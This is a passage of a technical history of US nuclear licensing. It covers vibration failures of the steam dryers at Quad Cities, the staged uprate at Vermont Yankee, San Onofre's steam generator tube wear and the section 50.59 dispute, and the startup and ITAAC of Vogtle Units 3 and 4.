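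Measuring the load at 105 percent power could have given a warning. In the example, the load at that point is 1.6 times the load at the original power, whereas scaling with the square of the steam speed would predict 1.1 times. But the crew at Quad Cities was watching moisture, which rose only after the dryer had begun to fail. At 150 Hz, a plate bends about 13 million times a day, so the 86 days that Unit 2's dryer lasted after the ascension tests amount to roughly a billion cycles. A normal moisture reading during nine days of testing therefore could not show that the dryer would survive.

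### New dryers and a repair to the source

Exelon installed replacement dryers in 2005 and fitted the one in Unit 2 with instruments. *Quad Cities Unit 2 Main Steam Line Acoustic Source Identification and Load Reduction* reports that data from this dryer and the steam lines confirmed that resonance in the valve pipes was the main source of the large pressure loads. The earlier repairs had stiffened the dryer or changed its natural frequencies without reducing the vibration at its source.

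Unit 2 returned to uprated power in June 2005 and Unit 1 in August. That December, an intermittent electrical fault led workers to inspect a relief valve in Unit 2, where they found badly worn parts in the mechanism that opens it. Other relief valves in both units were also damaged. These valves prevent excessive pressure in the reactor and can lower the pressure quickly so that emergency pumps can supply water. The NRC (2006) called the discovery "fortuitous" because, without the electrical fault, the wear would probably have continued until a valve failed to open or opened by mistake. The agency later rated Exelon's failure to keep the valves working properly as having low to moderate safety significance, according to an NRC press release. Installing a new dryer with instruments had addressed the earlier dryer failures, but the same vibration had worn out equipment with a real safety function.

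In the spring of 2006, Exelon attached side branches to the valve pipes in Unit 2 to change their resonance and absorb sound. Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff reviewed this work, which the agency described as a way to eliminate the source of the vibration.

During the same outage, workers found cracks in Unit 2's new dryer, including a branching one about 6 feet long in total. Exelon's *Q2R18 Concerns Related to Steam Dryer* (2006) traced that crack to an accident during installation. The dryer had not fit, and as a crane lifted it back out, its base caught on brackets in the vessel and bent. The crane's load display was broken, so nobody knew how hard it had pulled. Unit 1's new dryer had no such accident and no similar cracks, which supports Exelon's account. Exelon could not determine exactly how the cracks began, but it thought vibration in normal operation had then made them grow.

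### Vermont Yankee's slower ascent

While Exelon was dealing with these failures, Entergy was seeking a 20 percent uprate for its Vermont Yankee plant. In November 2005, before the uprate, Entergy reported 62 cracks in the plant's steam dryer, up from 16 a year earlier, according to the Rutland Herald's *Vermont Yankee has more cracks; probe demanded* (2005). Entergy had used more sophisticated inspection equipment, so the increase did not necessarily mean that the dryer was deteriorating quickly. John Hosler of the Electric Power Research Institute later said in Nuclear Engineering International's *Upgrading & Uprating* (2010) that dryer problems do not always come from uprates.

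The NRC approved the increase, from 1,593 to 1,912 megawatts thermal, on March 2, 2006. Manoly (2006), in *Staff Technical Basis for Continued Power Ascension of Vermont Yankee*, an agency memo, describes the procedure for reaching it:

- Operators could raise power by no more than 16 megawatts an hour and had to check data on the dryer hourly.
- They held power for 4 hours after every 40 megawatts, or 2.5 percent of the original limit.
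- They held it for 96 hours after every 80 megawatts, while workers inspected the plant, engineers analyzed the dryer and NRC staff reviewed the results.

At the maximum rate, operators could have completed the increase in about 20 hours. The long holds at 105, 110 and 115 percent added at least 12 days. Entergy also promised not to raise power if NRC staff found a safety concern, which gave the agency a larger role than it has at an ordinary hold point.

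Vermont Yankee's dryer had no instruments, so Entergy used strain gauges on the steam lines to measure how the pipe walls stretched as the pressure fluctuated. One computer model converted these readings into pressure on the dryer, and another calculated the stress in the metal. In a 2005 filing published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Entergy said it would add 32 gauges to make the measurements more accurate.

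The limits used the same Level 1 and Level 2 grades as startup tests. Level 1 was a stress of 13,600 psi, the fatigue limit in the engineering code, and operators who reached it had to reduce power. Level 2 was 80 percent of that, or 10,880 psi, and operators who reached it could not raise power further until engineers had justified the increase. Because the limits applied to each frequency separately, a single sharp peak could stop the ascent even if the total stress was low.

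On March 5, one steam line reached Level 2 at 105 percent of the original power. Entergy held power there and refined its measurements and models. It calculated that two kinds of pressure load produced stresses of 2,321 and 599 psi at the dryer's most heavily loaded point. Because the calculation was now less uncertain, Entergy raised the limits on the strain readings. On March 31, NRC staff said they did not object to an increase to 110 percent.

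If the readings in all four steam lines reached the new Level 1 limit, the projected stress would be 9,866 psi. Manoly described this as about 40 percent below the fatigue limit, but it is about 27 percent below. The staff also compared the new limits with measurements from Quad Cities Unit 2 and found that the Level 1 limit was significantly lower in the important high-frequency range.

On April 6, at 112.5 percent power, a peak at 143 Hz reached Level 2 again. In a second memo that month, Manoly reported that Entergy had increased its estimate of one model uncertainty from 15 to 25 percent. This lowered the limits at most frequencies, but Entergy raised them at the resonance peaks because those peaks added little to the total stress. The staff accepted an increase to 115 percent power on April 21.

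Entergy thus changed its limits twice after reaching them. As with Perry's feedwater pump limit, this was reasonable in principle because the underlying limit, here a stress of 13,600 psi, stayed the same. The two holds also gave engineers time to analyze new data before the steam moved any faster. But the case for continuing depended on the models, and NRC staff allowed the first increase before they had finished reviewing Entergy's assumptions about the models' uncertainty. A license condition gave Entergy 90 days from the uprate's approval to resolve the remaining uncertainties.

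### The dispute over large transient tests

The NRC applied some of these lessons to other plants. In 2007, it revised Regulatory Guide 1.20, which covers vibration tests of structures inside the reactor vessel, adding advice on steam dryers and resonance in steam lines. The 2006 edition of section 14.2.1 covered the wider question of which startup tests an owner should repeat after an extended uprate.

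Under that section, the owner compares its plan with the plant's original startup program. It should repeat every test first done at 80 percent power or above, and any lower-power test whose result the uprate invalidates, or explain why a repeat is unnecessary. Reviewers consider experience at similar plants, any new physical effects, and whether the owner's computer models still apply at the higher power.

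The main argument was about large transient tests, in which the crew deliberately disturbs the whole plant at high power, for example by closing all the main steam isolation valves at once or suddenly removing the generator's electrical load.

TVA's *Response to NRC's Request for Additional Information* (2005) argued against repeating these tests at Browns Ferry Unit 1 in Alabama. TVA wanted to restart the reactor, which had been idle since 1985, and raise its power limit from 3,293 to 3,952 megawatts thermal. After calls with NRC staff in February 2005, TVA rewrote its argument to follow a draft of section 14.2.1.

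TVA planned to raise power in steps of 5 percent or less and evaluate routine measurements before each new step. It said its modifications were not the first of their kind and introduced no new dependencies between systems. A separate restart program would test the equipment needed to shut the reactor down safely. Units 2 and 3 at the same plant had also run at 105 percent of their original power since the late 1990s.

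But TVA's own review found that changes to the feedwater and condensate pumps, the main steam isolation valves and the turbine controls were important to safety and involved several systems responding together. Tests of individual parts cannot fully show how such systems interact. Experience at Units 2 and 3 also covered only a quarter of the proposed 20 percent increase.

The NRC's *Generic Guidelines for Extended Power Uprate Testing Programs* (2002), the draft that TVA had followed, gave owners a numerical argument for omitting a test. It normally treated a loss of less than about 10 percent of the available safety margin as minimal. If a pressure limit were 1,375 psi and the calculated peak rose from 1,275 to 1,283 psi, the margin would shrink from 100 to 92 psi, a loss of 8 percent. But both peaks come from a model, and a large transient test is one way to check that model. The draft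 said that owners did not need to repeat transient tests to validate the models, because NRC staff reviewed the models separately.

In an NRC hearing, an opposition group called the New England Coalition challenged the omission of these tests at Vermont Yankee. NRC staff submitted their testimony on May 17, 2006, according to an NRC filing in the case. By then the uprate had been in effect for more than two months, and the reactor had run well above its old limit.

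The Quad Cities failures are weaker evidence for large transient tests than they may seem, because such a test lasts seconds or minutes and the dryers cracked after weeks or months of steady vibration. The slow ascent at Vermont Yankee could reveal a resonance, but it could not show how the plant would respond if all its isolation valves closed at the new power level. An owner that skips the transient tests therefore needs good evidence for its models, however carefully it raises power.

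These questions matter again because the US government wants more electricity from existing reactors. In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14302, which set a goal of adding 5 gigawatts through uprates by 2030. US reactors can produce roughly 97 gigawatts, so a 2 percent increase at every plant would add less than 2 gigawatts. Meeting the goal will require larger uprates at some plants.

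The conditions for raising power still depend on the type of uprate and on each plant's license. Section 14.2.1 covers only extended uprates, so an owner seeking a smaller increase need not make the same comparison with its original startup tests. But resonance depends on steam speed and pipe shape, and can appear after a small increase. Vermont Yankee reached its first Level 2 limit at 105 percent, within the usual range of a stretch uprate.

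## Change control and the San Onofre steam generators, 2009 to 2013

Exelon and Entergy needed the NRC's approval for their uprates because they were changing a limit in the license. Southern California Edison was not trying to increase power when it replaced the steam generators at San Onofre, a plant with two working pressurized water reactors on the California coast. The company itself decided that the replacement did not need the NRC's approval. One of the new steam generators leaked after 11 months, and neither reactor ran after January 2012.

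### Eight questions about a change

Section 50.59 of the NRC's regulations sets out when a licensee may change its plant without a license amendment. The change must not require new operating limits in the license, and the licensee must be able to answer no to eight questions. The table groups and paraphrases them from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes, tests, and experiments*:

| Questions | Would the change do any of the following? |
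|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Make a known type of accident more frequent, or a malfunction of important equipment more likely, by more than a minimal amount |
| 3 and 4 | Make the consequences of such an accident or malfunction more than minimally worse |
| 5 and 6 | Make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result |
| 7 | Exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains fission products |
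| 8 | Depart from a method of calculation described in the safety analysis report |

The first four questions allow small increases in risk. The NRC adopted this wording in 1999. Under the earlier rule, a change needed approval if it raised an "unreviewed safety question", a term that agency staff had proposed to delete (NRC 1999).

The regulation doesn't define "minimal" numerically. Suppose engineers borrowed the 10 percent rule of thumb for safety margins from the NRC's 2002 draft on uprate testing. For an accident with a calculated dose of 10 units and a limit of 25, a change could then raise the dose to 11 without approval, but not to 12. Any such rule is harder to apply to the likelihood of a malfunction, because engineers have no failure record for equipment that has never run.

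The eighth question has its own exceptions. A licensee may adjust part of a method if the results are conservative or essentially the same. It may switch to another method only if the NRC has approved that method "for the intended application".

The licensee first screens each change to see whether it could adversely affect something the safety report describes. Most changes could not, so they are never evaluated against the eight criteria. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014) reported an average of 475 screenings and five full evaluations per reactor each year. Since 1989, 53 of the 65 plants with steam generators had replaced them under this rule, and six had first obtained a license amendment. In June 2026 the NRC endorsed an alternative to the eight criteria, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change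 Guide*.

The rule determines who reviews a change before the licensee makes it. A licensee that answers no to every question still has to make sure the new equipment works.

### What Edison replaced

Each San Onofre reactor had two steam generators, about 65 feet tall, with thousands of thin tubes that carried the reactor coolant. The steam made around the tubes left the containment building for the turbine, so the tubes were also part of the barrier between the coolant and the outside world.

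The original generators, made by Combustion Engineering, were wearing out years before the operating licenses expired in 2022. Edison hired Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in September 2004 to build four new ones, in a project that it expected to cost about $680 million. The table draws on the Inspector General's report and on the NRC's *San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station* (2012), by a team of inspectors who investigated the later failure:

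| Feature | Original | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tubes | 9,350 | 9,727 |
| Tube material | Alloy 600 | Alloy 690, which resists cracking better |
| Tube wall | 0.048 inch | 0.043 inch |
| Weight | 620 tons | 643.6 tons |
| Support for the plate that holds the tube ends | Central cylinder | None, but a thicker plate |
| Tube shape | U-bends and square bends | All U-bends |
| Supports at the top | Diagonal bars and vertical straps | Six sets of V-shaped bars between the tubes |

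Several of these changes were meant to prevent wear. In the old design, water and steam moved fast near the central cylinder, and tubes there rubbed against the diagonal bars. Removing the cylinder was supposed to eliminate the fast flow. The inspectors noted that such changes were common in replacement generators.

Edison concluded in its screening that none of the physical changes needed a full evaluation. It sent forward only three items, all concerning methods of calculation. One was a switch from a stress analysis program called ANSYS to another called ABAQUS. The others involved earthquake analysis and the effects of thinning tube walls. In the full evaluation, Edison marked the first seven questions "N/A" and answered no to the eighth.

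Two NRC specialists who reviewed this work for the Inspector General found large gaps. For example, the screening called the new materials a "vast improvement" without supporting the claim. Under industry guidance the NRC had accepted, a change counts as adverse if the licensee has to redo its analysis to show that equipment still meets its requirements. Edison had redone its analysis for parts of the project without carrying out the full evaluation. The Inspector General's staff also found at least 14 changes of method that the screening did not list.

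The calculation that mattered most was Mitsubishi's computer prediction of how steam and water would flow among the tubes, and none of these lapses concerned it. San Onofre's safety report did not describe the model that engineers had used for the original generators. An NRC inspector therefore concluded that Edison had not departed from a described method, so the eighth question did not apply to the new model.

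### The inspection in 2009

In August and September 2009, just before workers began installing the new generators in Unit 2, three NRC inspectors visited San Onofre to check how Edison used section 50.59. The steam generator package was one of 35 items they sampled. They reported no significant problems.

If San Onofre was an average plant, its two reactors produced about 2,850 screenings and 30 full evaluations in the three years between such inspections. The team read 15 of the screenings and 8 of the evaluations. The inspector assigned to the steam generators spent two or three days on them. It was roughly his second inspection of this kind, and he told the Inspector General that he went into it "right out of college". One of his colleagues had not yet qualified as an inspector.

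The inspector now thought he would question the missing methods. Questioning them might have forced Edison to improve its paperwork, but the team's task was to judge whether the company had followed the rule, not whether the tubes would vibrate.

In late 2004 and early 2005, Edison's auditors found weaknesses in how Mitsubishi controlled its design work, and they kept extra oversight in place until May 2006. Like the NRC's approval of quality assurance at Diablo Canyon, this oversight did not stop a bad calculation from reaching the finished equipment.

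### Tubes that struck each other

At 3:05 p.m. on January 31, 2012, monitors at Unit 3 detected radioactivity in gas from the condenser. Reactor coolant was leaking through a tube into the steam system at about 75 gallons a day, half the rate the license allowed. But the leak rate was rising by more than 30 gallons a day every hour, and the plant's procedures required a rapid shutdown. Operators tripped the reactor at 5:31 p.m.

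Edison estimated that the release gave a member of the public a dose of 0.0000452 millirem, less than a two-millionth of the annual limit. The other tubes were more worrying. Workers pressure-tested 129 of them, and eight failed, all in the generator that had leaked. The NRC said those tubes could have failed in some accidents, letting much more coolant escape into the steam system.

The tubes had worn by hitting each other. They were three-quarters of an inch wide and about a quarter of an inch apart, and some had vibrated enough to touch at the top, where they curved. The inspectors and Edison attributed the vibration to fluid-elastic instability. A tube in flowing steam and water moves slightly, its movement changes the flow around it and its neighbors, and the changed flow pushes it further. Damping removes energy faster than the flow supplies it when the flow is slow, but above a critical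 speed the vibration grows until something stops it.

Engineers commonly estimate the critical speed as

U = K × f × √(mδ/ρ)

where f is the tube's natural frequency, m is its mass per unit of length, δ is its damping, ρ is the density of the fluid, and K is a constant from experiments. At Quad Cities, the vibration peaked where two frequencies matched. Here a higher speed only makes matters worse.

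Two features of the new generators reduced the margin. One was a high void fraction, the share of the fluid's volume that is steam. A mixture with more steam is less dense and moves faster, and it contains less liquid to damp the tubes' vibration.

The other was weak support in one direction. The V-shaped bars sat between the tubes and blocked them from moving sideways, out of the plane of the U, but only friction kept a tube from sliding along the bars within that plane. The inspectors found that the bars did not press on the tubes hard enough. In a straight tube, doubling the length between supports cuts the natural frequency to a quarter, so the critical speed can fall by about three-quarters if one bar midway between two others stops gripping.

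Mitsubishi's model predicted slower flow than the generators produced. Engineers consider a tube unstable when the flow speed divided by the critical speed is above 1. In a hypothetical case with a critical speed of 8 meters per second, a model that predicts a flow speed of 5 gives a ratio of 0.63, but if the true speed is 10, the ratio is 1.25. The same modeling error can make the design look safe and lead the licensee to answer no, in good faith, to the second question, on the likelihood of a malfunction.

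It is unclear how much warning Edison had. A former deputy head of the NRC's regional office told the Inspector General that Edison knew some calculated speeds and stability ratios looked wrong but judged them acceptable. A branch chief in the same office said the evidence suggested that Edison did not know about the error in the computer code.

Unit 2 had already shut down for refueling when Unit 3 leaked. Unit 2's generators had run for the equivalent of 1.7 years at full power, longer than Unit 3's, yet a first inspection found no wear from tubes striking each other. A more sensitive probe later found such wear on two tubes, about 14 percent of the way through the wall. The inspectors thought changes in manufacturing might have left larger gaps between the bars and tubes in Unit 3. But they concluded that Unit 2 was susceptible to the same vibration because its design and steam conditions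 were similar.

### Reduced power as a remedy

On March 27, 2012, the NRC issued a confirmatory action letter, the same kind of document it had used at Seabrook. Edison committed to finding the cause and preventing further damage, and neither reactor could restart until the NRC had concluded in writing that that reactor could run without undue risk.

Edison replied in October with a plan to restart Unit 2 alone, at 70 percent power. At lower power the reactor makes less steam, so the mixture moves past the tubes more slowly and contains a smaller share of steam. If the speed in the example above fell in proportion to power, the stability ratio would drop from 1.25 to 0.88.

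The calculation still depended on how firmly the bars hold the tubes, which was one of the things the designers had misjudged. Engineers now had wear measurements from both reactors to check their models against, but the measurements came from running near full power. Exelon had been in a better position when it reduced power at Quad Cities, because its reactors had run at the old limit for decades. Edison had no comparable record of running the new generators at 70 percent power.

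Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, had petitioned the NRC in June 2012 to suspend San Onofre's licenses until Edison obtained an amendment for the new generators. It also argued that the discussions under the confirmatory action letter amounted to a license amendment, which would entitle the public to a hearing. In November the commissioners sent the first issue to the NRC staff and the second to a licensing board.

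The three judges ruled for the group on May 13, 2013, in the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order (Resolving Issues Referred by the Commission in CLI-12-20)* (2013), usually cited as LBP-13-7. They gave three reasons for treating the restart as a license amendment: Edison would run the reactor without being able to meet all its operating limits, it would go beyond what its license allowed, and the plan was a test or experiment that needed approval under section 50.59.

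An owner can normally run a reactor at 70 percent power without anyone's approval. San Onofre was different because 70 percent was now the most Edison was prepared to defend, while the license assumed steam generators that were sound at full power. The ruling concerned the procedure for approving the restart. A commenter quoted in *FOE's manipulative legal strategy for closing nuclear reactors*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, correctly noted that the judges had not called the restart unsafe.

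Edison announced on June 7 that it would close both reactors. It gave no reason in its formal letter to the NRC. Friends of the Earth (2013) attributed the closure to the ruling, which would have exposed the restart to further legal delay. NRC staff then filed a motion asking the commissioners to vacate the ruling, arguing that the closure had made it moot. Friends of the Earth accused the staff of trying to erase the record. A dispute at Shoreham had also become moot, in that case because the owner had finished its tests.

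### Did the replacement need an amendment?

Critics mainly complained that Edison had planned the project to avoid review. Fairewinds, a consultancy that analyzed the failure for Friends of the Earth, quoted Edison as calling the use of section 50.59 a "major premise" of the replacement. Fairewinds also said Edison told the NRC in 2006 that the new generators would meet the same design specifications as the old ones.

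The first point shows intent, but a company may legitimately design a replacement to stay within the rule, and most owners had used the same rule for their steam generators. The second point needs qualification because, according to the Inspector General, Edison's briefing paper from June 2006 listed the extra tubes, the added weight, the new alloy and an improved design for the bars. So the NRC knew that the generators were not identical, even if it did not know how the differences would affect the flow.

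The agency's inspection team concluded in July 2012 that Edison had appropriately reviewed the major design changes. It left open questions about two changes in calculation methods, including the switch to ABAQUS. In November, a follow-up team decided that neither change would have required a license amendment and cited Edison for a minor record-keeping violation.

The Inspector General criticized that reasoning because the follow-up team had looked for "similar" uses of ABAQUS, while the rule requires approval for the intended use. The regional office later defended its conclusion by pointing to the Comanche Peak plant in Texas, where the NRC had approved the program for analyzing pipes. The acting head of the NRC's reactor licensing office thought it debatable whether this was the best example. But he also thought that changing programs might be only an adjustment to the existing method,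 and the rule treats such adjustments more leniently.

This dispute mattered for how the NRC applies its rule, but resolving it would not have prevented the leak. ABAQUS and ANSYS calculate stress in metal, but the main error was in a model of steam and water.

The NRC instead penalized Edison for the design. In September 2013 it reported on the two remaining questions about the cause of the wear (NRC, 2013). That December it issued a final finding of low to moderate safety significance for Unit 3 because Edison had failed to verify the flow and vibration design.

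The Inspector General's report concluded that there was "no assurance" the 2009 inspectors had been right that Edison did not need an amendment, but it did not rule that Edison had needed one. The acting licensing chief could not decide either way, because nobody knew whether Edison had assessed the missing methods. The deputy head of the regional office said finding out would take more inspection and questioned whether that was a sensible use of resources at a closed plant.

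The agency's own review, which the NRC (2015) published the following March, covered eight topics and listed 17 improvements.

### Would a review have found the fault?

Officials were just as divided on whether a license review would have prevented the failure. The former head of the regional office called the generators "basically unlicensable". *San Onofre Report Faults Oversight by Regulators* (Lee, 2014) identified him as Elmo Collins, who had signed the 2012 inspection report. Collins said reviewers would have noticed the design's 95 percent acceptance limit for void fraction, when no other plant exceeded 90 percent. At 95 percent, the steam-water mixture contains half as much liquid by volume as at 90 percent.

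His former deputy agreed that the NRC would have rejected the design. He also thought the replacement had failed the second of the eight questions, because the flow conditions and weak supports more than minimally increased the likelihood of a malfunction. Some of his colleagues thought it unfair to judge Edison by facts that nobody knew at the time.

The deputy who succeeded him doubted that a review would have helped. He said that if an applicant explains its model and reports the result, the NRC may accept the result and miss an error in the code or its inputs. The acting licensing chief was also skeptical, saying that the amendment process exists to protect public safety, not to save a company from a bad investment, and that the leak had stayed well within what the plant's accident analysis allowed.

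The skeptics are probably right that a reviewer would have missed the error. A stability ratio of 0.63 would have given no obvious reason to suspect that the true value was 1.25, and the startup comparisons of predicted and measured behavior covered the reactor core, not the flow among these tubes. Collins's argument still holds because a reviewer could have questioned the 95 percent limit without knowing that the code was wrong. But the NRC had no fixed limit on void fraction, so Edison might have satisfied the reviewer with more results from the same model.

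A separate calculation would have been harder to answer that way. After the leak, an engineer from the NRC's research office ran an independent model of the generators and found inconsistencies with the model used in the design. So the agency could run such a check, but its staff might not have done so even for a license amendment. Under section 50.59, they had no application to review. "They screwed it up and we didn't pick it up," one of the NRC's most senior managers told the Inspector General.

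## Vogtle and the rule changes that followed, 2012 to 2026

Ten days after the steam generator tube leaked at San Onofre, the NRC licensed two new reactors at Vogtle, a Georgia plant that already had two. The new reactors, Units 3 and 4, are Westinghouse AP1000 pressurized water reactors. They were the first to go through the whole Part 52 process, from combined license to full power. Southern Nuclear Operating Company runs the plant for Georgia Power and three other owners. The NRC also licensed two AP1000s at V.C. Summer in South Carolina that March, but their owner stopped building them in July 2017.

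### From 875 criteria to 398

The table compares the two Vogtle units. Most of the figures come from NRC's *10 CFR 52.103(g) Basis Document, Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Unit 3* and the matching document for Unit 4, in which agency staff explained why each reactor could load fuel.

| | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|
| ITAAC from the certified design | 819 | 818 |
| ITAAC specific to the site | 56 | 51 |
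| Total in the original license | 875 | 869 |
| Total at completion | 398 | 364 |
| Notice that all ITAAC were complete | July 29, 2022 | July 20, 2023 |
| 103(g) finding | August 3, 2022 | July 28, 2023 |
| NRC hours of direct ITAAC inspection (estimate: 15,000) | About 19,350 | About 10,200 |

The totals fell because Southern Nuclear asked the NRC to merge similar entries and delete duplicates. Every closure notice needed several internal reviews before submission, so fewer entries meant less paperwork. *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons-Learned Report* (Nist and Lopez-Santiago, 2024) presents the findings of an NRC working group on Vogtle and V.C. Summer, which pointed out that the company could have sent notices for several ITAAC together without changing the license. Merging also had a drawback, because Southern Nuclear could not close a large combined entry until all the work was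 finished, even if it had completed most of it years earlier.

The smaller number therefore means that outsiders could see fewer separate results along the way, not necessarily that the company checked less than half as much.

NRC staff read every closure notice and rejected any that merely stated that a criterion was met. Each notice had to summarize what the company had done and why the result was good enough. Inspectors independently checked whether the work had happened as described, but only for a selected sample of ITAAC. When the agency authorized Unit 3 to start, Andrea Veil, who headed its reactor office, said the NRC had "independently verified" that the unit was properly built, according to POWER's *Vogtle 3 Gets NRC’s Approval to Begin Operation*. That fairly describes the sample, but for the other ITAAC the agency relied on the company's account and on its own general oversight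 of the project.

Vogtle's two licenses kept changing during construction. By August 2023, the NRC had finished reviewing 195 requests to amend them, or about one every three weeks since 2012. More than half also needed an exemption from the certified design. The average review grew from 164 days in 2013 to 250 in 2016. Managers then set a goal of finishing 90 percent of reviews within 180 days. The NRC met that time limit for 63 percent of all the requests, though it usually answered by the date Southern Nuclear had asked for. The company could also ask to start a change before the review ended, at the risk of having to undo it.

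### Cables that were too close together

The most serious known construction problem at Unit 3 involved electrical cables. Safety equipment has redundant power and control circuits, and designers keep them apart so that one fire or electrical fault cannot disable them all. Reviewers had found a similar separation problem at Diablo Canyon, but at Vogtle the design was sound and the builders had not followed it.

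The first sign came in July 2020, when the company found nuts that did not sit properly in their channels on the racks that hold the safety batteries. It later found loose connections and cross braces that did not match the manufacturer's instructions. According to an NRC special inspection report, *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Units 3 and 4* (2021), staff had seen several of these faults but treated them as unfinished work and fixed them without filing reports. Each repair may have been adequate, but without reports nobody could see the pattern. Perry's rule that engineers need not record an early failure once a system passed had the same weakness.

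In November and December 2020, workers filed 57 reports about cable separation. The company began a wider investigation and issued a stop-work order on March 18, 2021. Its quality control inspectors had already examined some of the faulty installations, and the NRC listed 26 cases in which they had missed the problem. In April the company concluded that the root cause was a culture in which people did not follow or enforce standards and managers did not consistently correct these failures. In July it extended the search to wiring inside electrical cabinets, where safety cables had to be at least an inch from other cables.

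The NRC sent a special inspection team in June. The team's August report gave two preliminary findings, one of low to moderate safety significance and one that the agency had so far rated only as more than very low. A third finding, on the cable supports, was of very low significance.

The NRC saw no immediate danger because the reactor had no fuel, and the company had to meet the ITAAC on cable separation before it could load any. The project was years late by 2021, but managers could not accept a smaller gap on their own authority where the ITAAC set a separation distance.

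But people found the fault by walking through the plant and reporting what they saw, not by applying the criterion, and a careless inspector could have signed off a closure notice for the same cables. *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Units 3 and 4* (Coovert, 2022) describes the NRC's later checks for several of these ITAAC. Inspectors again visited only a sample of rooms, three in the containment building and five in the auxiliary building. They compared cables with drawings and work records and found no remaining problems.

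### Five days to a finding

Southern Nuclear told the NRC on July 29, 2022 that all 398 ITAAC for Vogtle Unit 3 were complete, and the agency made the 103(g) finding five days later. The finding for Unit 4 took eight days. Finished reactors at Shoreham and Seabrook had waited years for a full-power license.

The law gives this decision to the Commission, but in 2013 the commissioners delegated it to their staff. The staff prepared for it long before the last test. Lawyers and managers reviewed drafts of the supporting documents in advance so they would only have to read the final changes. The staff had also checked most closure notices as they arrived, and the large number of notices expected at the end did not come.

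Preparing the documents early was sensible, because nearly all the evidence was already available. But it might also have made a late objection harder to raise, since a favorable decision was ready to sign. No relevant problem emerged in the last days at either unit, so we can't tell from Vogtle how the staff would have handled one.

### What the license required at each step

NRC's *Combined License, Vogtle Electric Generating Plant Unit 3* divided the rest of the startup into four steps:

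| Permission | What Southern Nuclear had to certify first | Did the NRC also have to make a finding? |
|---|---|---|
| Load fuel and test the reactor before criticality | Five preoperational tests specific to the design, and all ITAAC | Yes, the 103(g) finding |
| Run at up to 5 percent power | The tests before criticality | No |
| Run at up to 100 percent power, for testing only | First criticality and the low-power tests | No |
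| Operate normally at up to 3,400 megawatts thermal | The power ascension tests | No |

The last three permissions took effect "upon submission" of the company's written notice, and the NRC did not have to reply. Utility Dive quoted Georgia Power as saying, after the 103(g) finding, that Southern Nuclear needed no further NRC findings to load fuel or begin startup.

The notices could be very short. In *Combined License (COL) License Condition 2.D.(5)(d) Completion of Power Ascension Tests*, dated July 28, 2023, Coleman (2023) certified to the agency in one sentence that the company had successfully completed Unit 3's power ascension tests. The letter included no results.

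Before each notice, the company had to confirm that the results were "within the range of acceptable values predicted", or that the systems performed their specified functions. The second option is looser, because a pump that delivers less than predicted but still enough to cool the reactor performs its function, and the company can proceed. That may be the right decision for the pump, but as the physics tests show, a missed prediction can also reveal an error in the model behind other calculations, and the license did not require the company to resolve that error before proceeding.

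The company still had good reasons to be truthful and careful. It had to report any violation of these conditions within 24 hours, and a false notice could lead to penalties. NRC inspectors were at the plant throughout. The NRC instructed them to examine at least four startup tests per unit, at about 80 hours each, and to analyze the results independently. It also told them not to ask a company to delay a test until they arrived.

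Vermont Yankee's operators had sought a smaller power increase, yet they had to stop for long holds while the NRC reviewed it. At Vogtle, the company could take a new reactor from 5 percent to full power without waiting for the NRC. The failures at Quad Cities had given the NRC more reason to worry about Vermont Yankee's steam dryer, but the AP1000 was also new to American operators.

The conditions were no longer needed once both reactors were running. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later amended the licenses to remove the testing requirements.

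### Unit 3 from fuel loading to commercial operation

When Unit 3 received permission to load fuel, the company hoped to put it into service at the end of March 2023, according to World Nuclear News' *Vogtle 3 approved to load fuel*. The company loaded the fuel in October 2022 and began heating the plant with the coolant pumps.

The pipes then started to leak and vibrate. The reactor was hot but had never been critical. Under the plant's operating limits, crews had to cool the plant down before repairing some of these faults, which would have meant reheating it and repeating tests. Engineers had based those limits on the worst case, a full core that had been running at full power, but Unit 3's new core had hardly any decay heat to remove. The NRC granted an emergency amendment in January 2023 and another urgent one in February so that workers could make the repairs with the plant hot.

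Both requests were reasonable on safety grounds, but the company and the NRC had to handle them in a hurry. For Unit 4, Southern Nuclear asked in advance that some of the limits take effect only when the reactor first became critical. The working group suggested that future applicants consider doing the same.

The company's forecasts show roughly how long the faults delayed Unit 3. In January 2023, it moved the date for commercial operation from the end of March to April because of a vibrating pipe in a cooling system. In February, it reported a dripping valve and a problem with water flow through the coolant pumps, and moved the date to May or June. The forecast had not changed when the reactor became critical in March, according to POWER's *Vogtle 3 Reaches Initial Criticality, Marking Pivotal Nuclear Startup Milestone*. In June, after the unit had reached full power, workers had to replace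 a worn hydrogen seal in the generator, which pushed the date into July. Unit 3 entered commercial operation on July 31, four months later than the company had forecast before the January delay.

These delays show when the faults appeared, but they are not exact repair times, because crews worked on several problems at once. The pipe vibration required a hot plant but not a chain reaction, so the crew found it while the fuel was still only mildly radioactive. The seal problem was outside the reactor and threatened the schedule more than safety.

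Unit 4 entered commercial operation in April 2024. It had a vibrating pipe in its cooling system, although engineers had already dealt with a similar problem at Unit 3.

### Criteria that cost effort without adding safety

The working group that Nist and Lopez-Santiago oversaw found several ITAAC that had taken time to satisfy without making the plant safer:

- One required nitrogen for a test of tanks that inject water into the reactor. The plant's nitrogen system was unfinished, and compressed air would have worked just as well, but the company needed a license amendment and an exemption to use it.
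- Another required a coating inside containment to have a dry density of at least 100 pounds per cubic foot, so that loose flakes would tend to sink instead of drifting toward the cooling system's screens. One batch measured 99.88, or about 0.1 percent too low. The company had to write an analysis to justify it, and the NRC had to review the analysis.
- Some entries covered an entire section of an engineering code when their purpose was only to show that pipes and vessels would hold pressure. Spatter from welding then became an obstacle to closing them.
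- One called for an inspection of certain instrument cables as installed, before fuel loading. Workers could install them only after the fuel was in place.

The group recommended that future ITAAC specify only the essential parts of a test, define their terms and allow some flexibility in the numbers. It also supported a category of minor findings, which the NRC had created during construction so that trivial departures would not be treated like dangerous ones.

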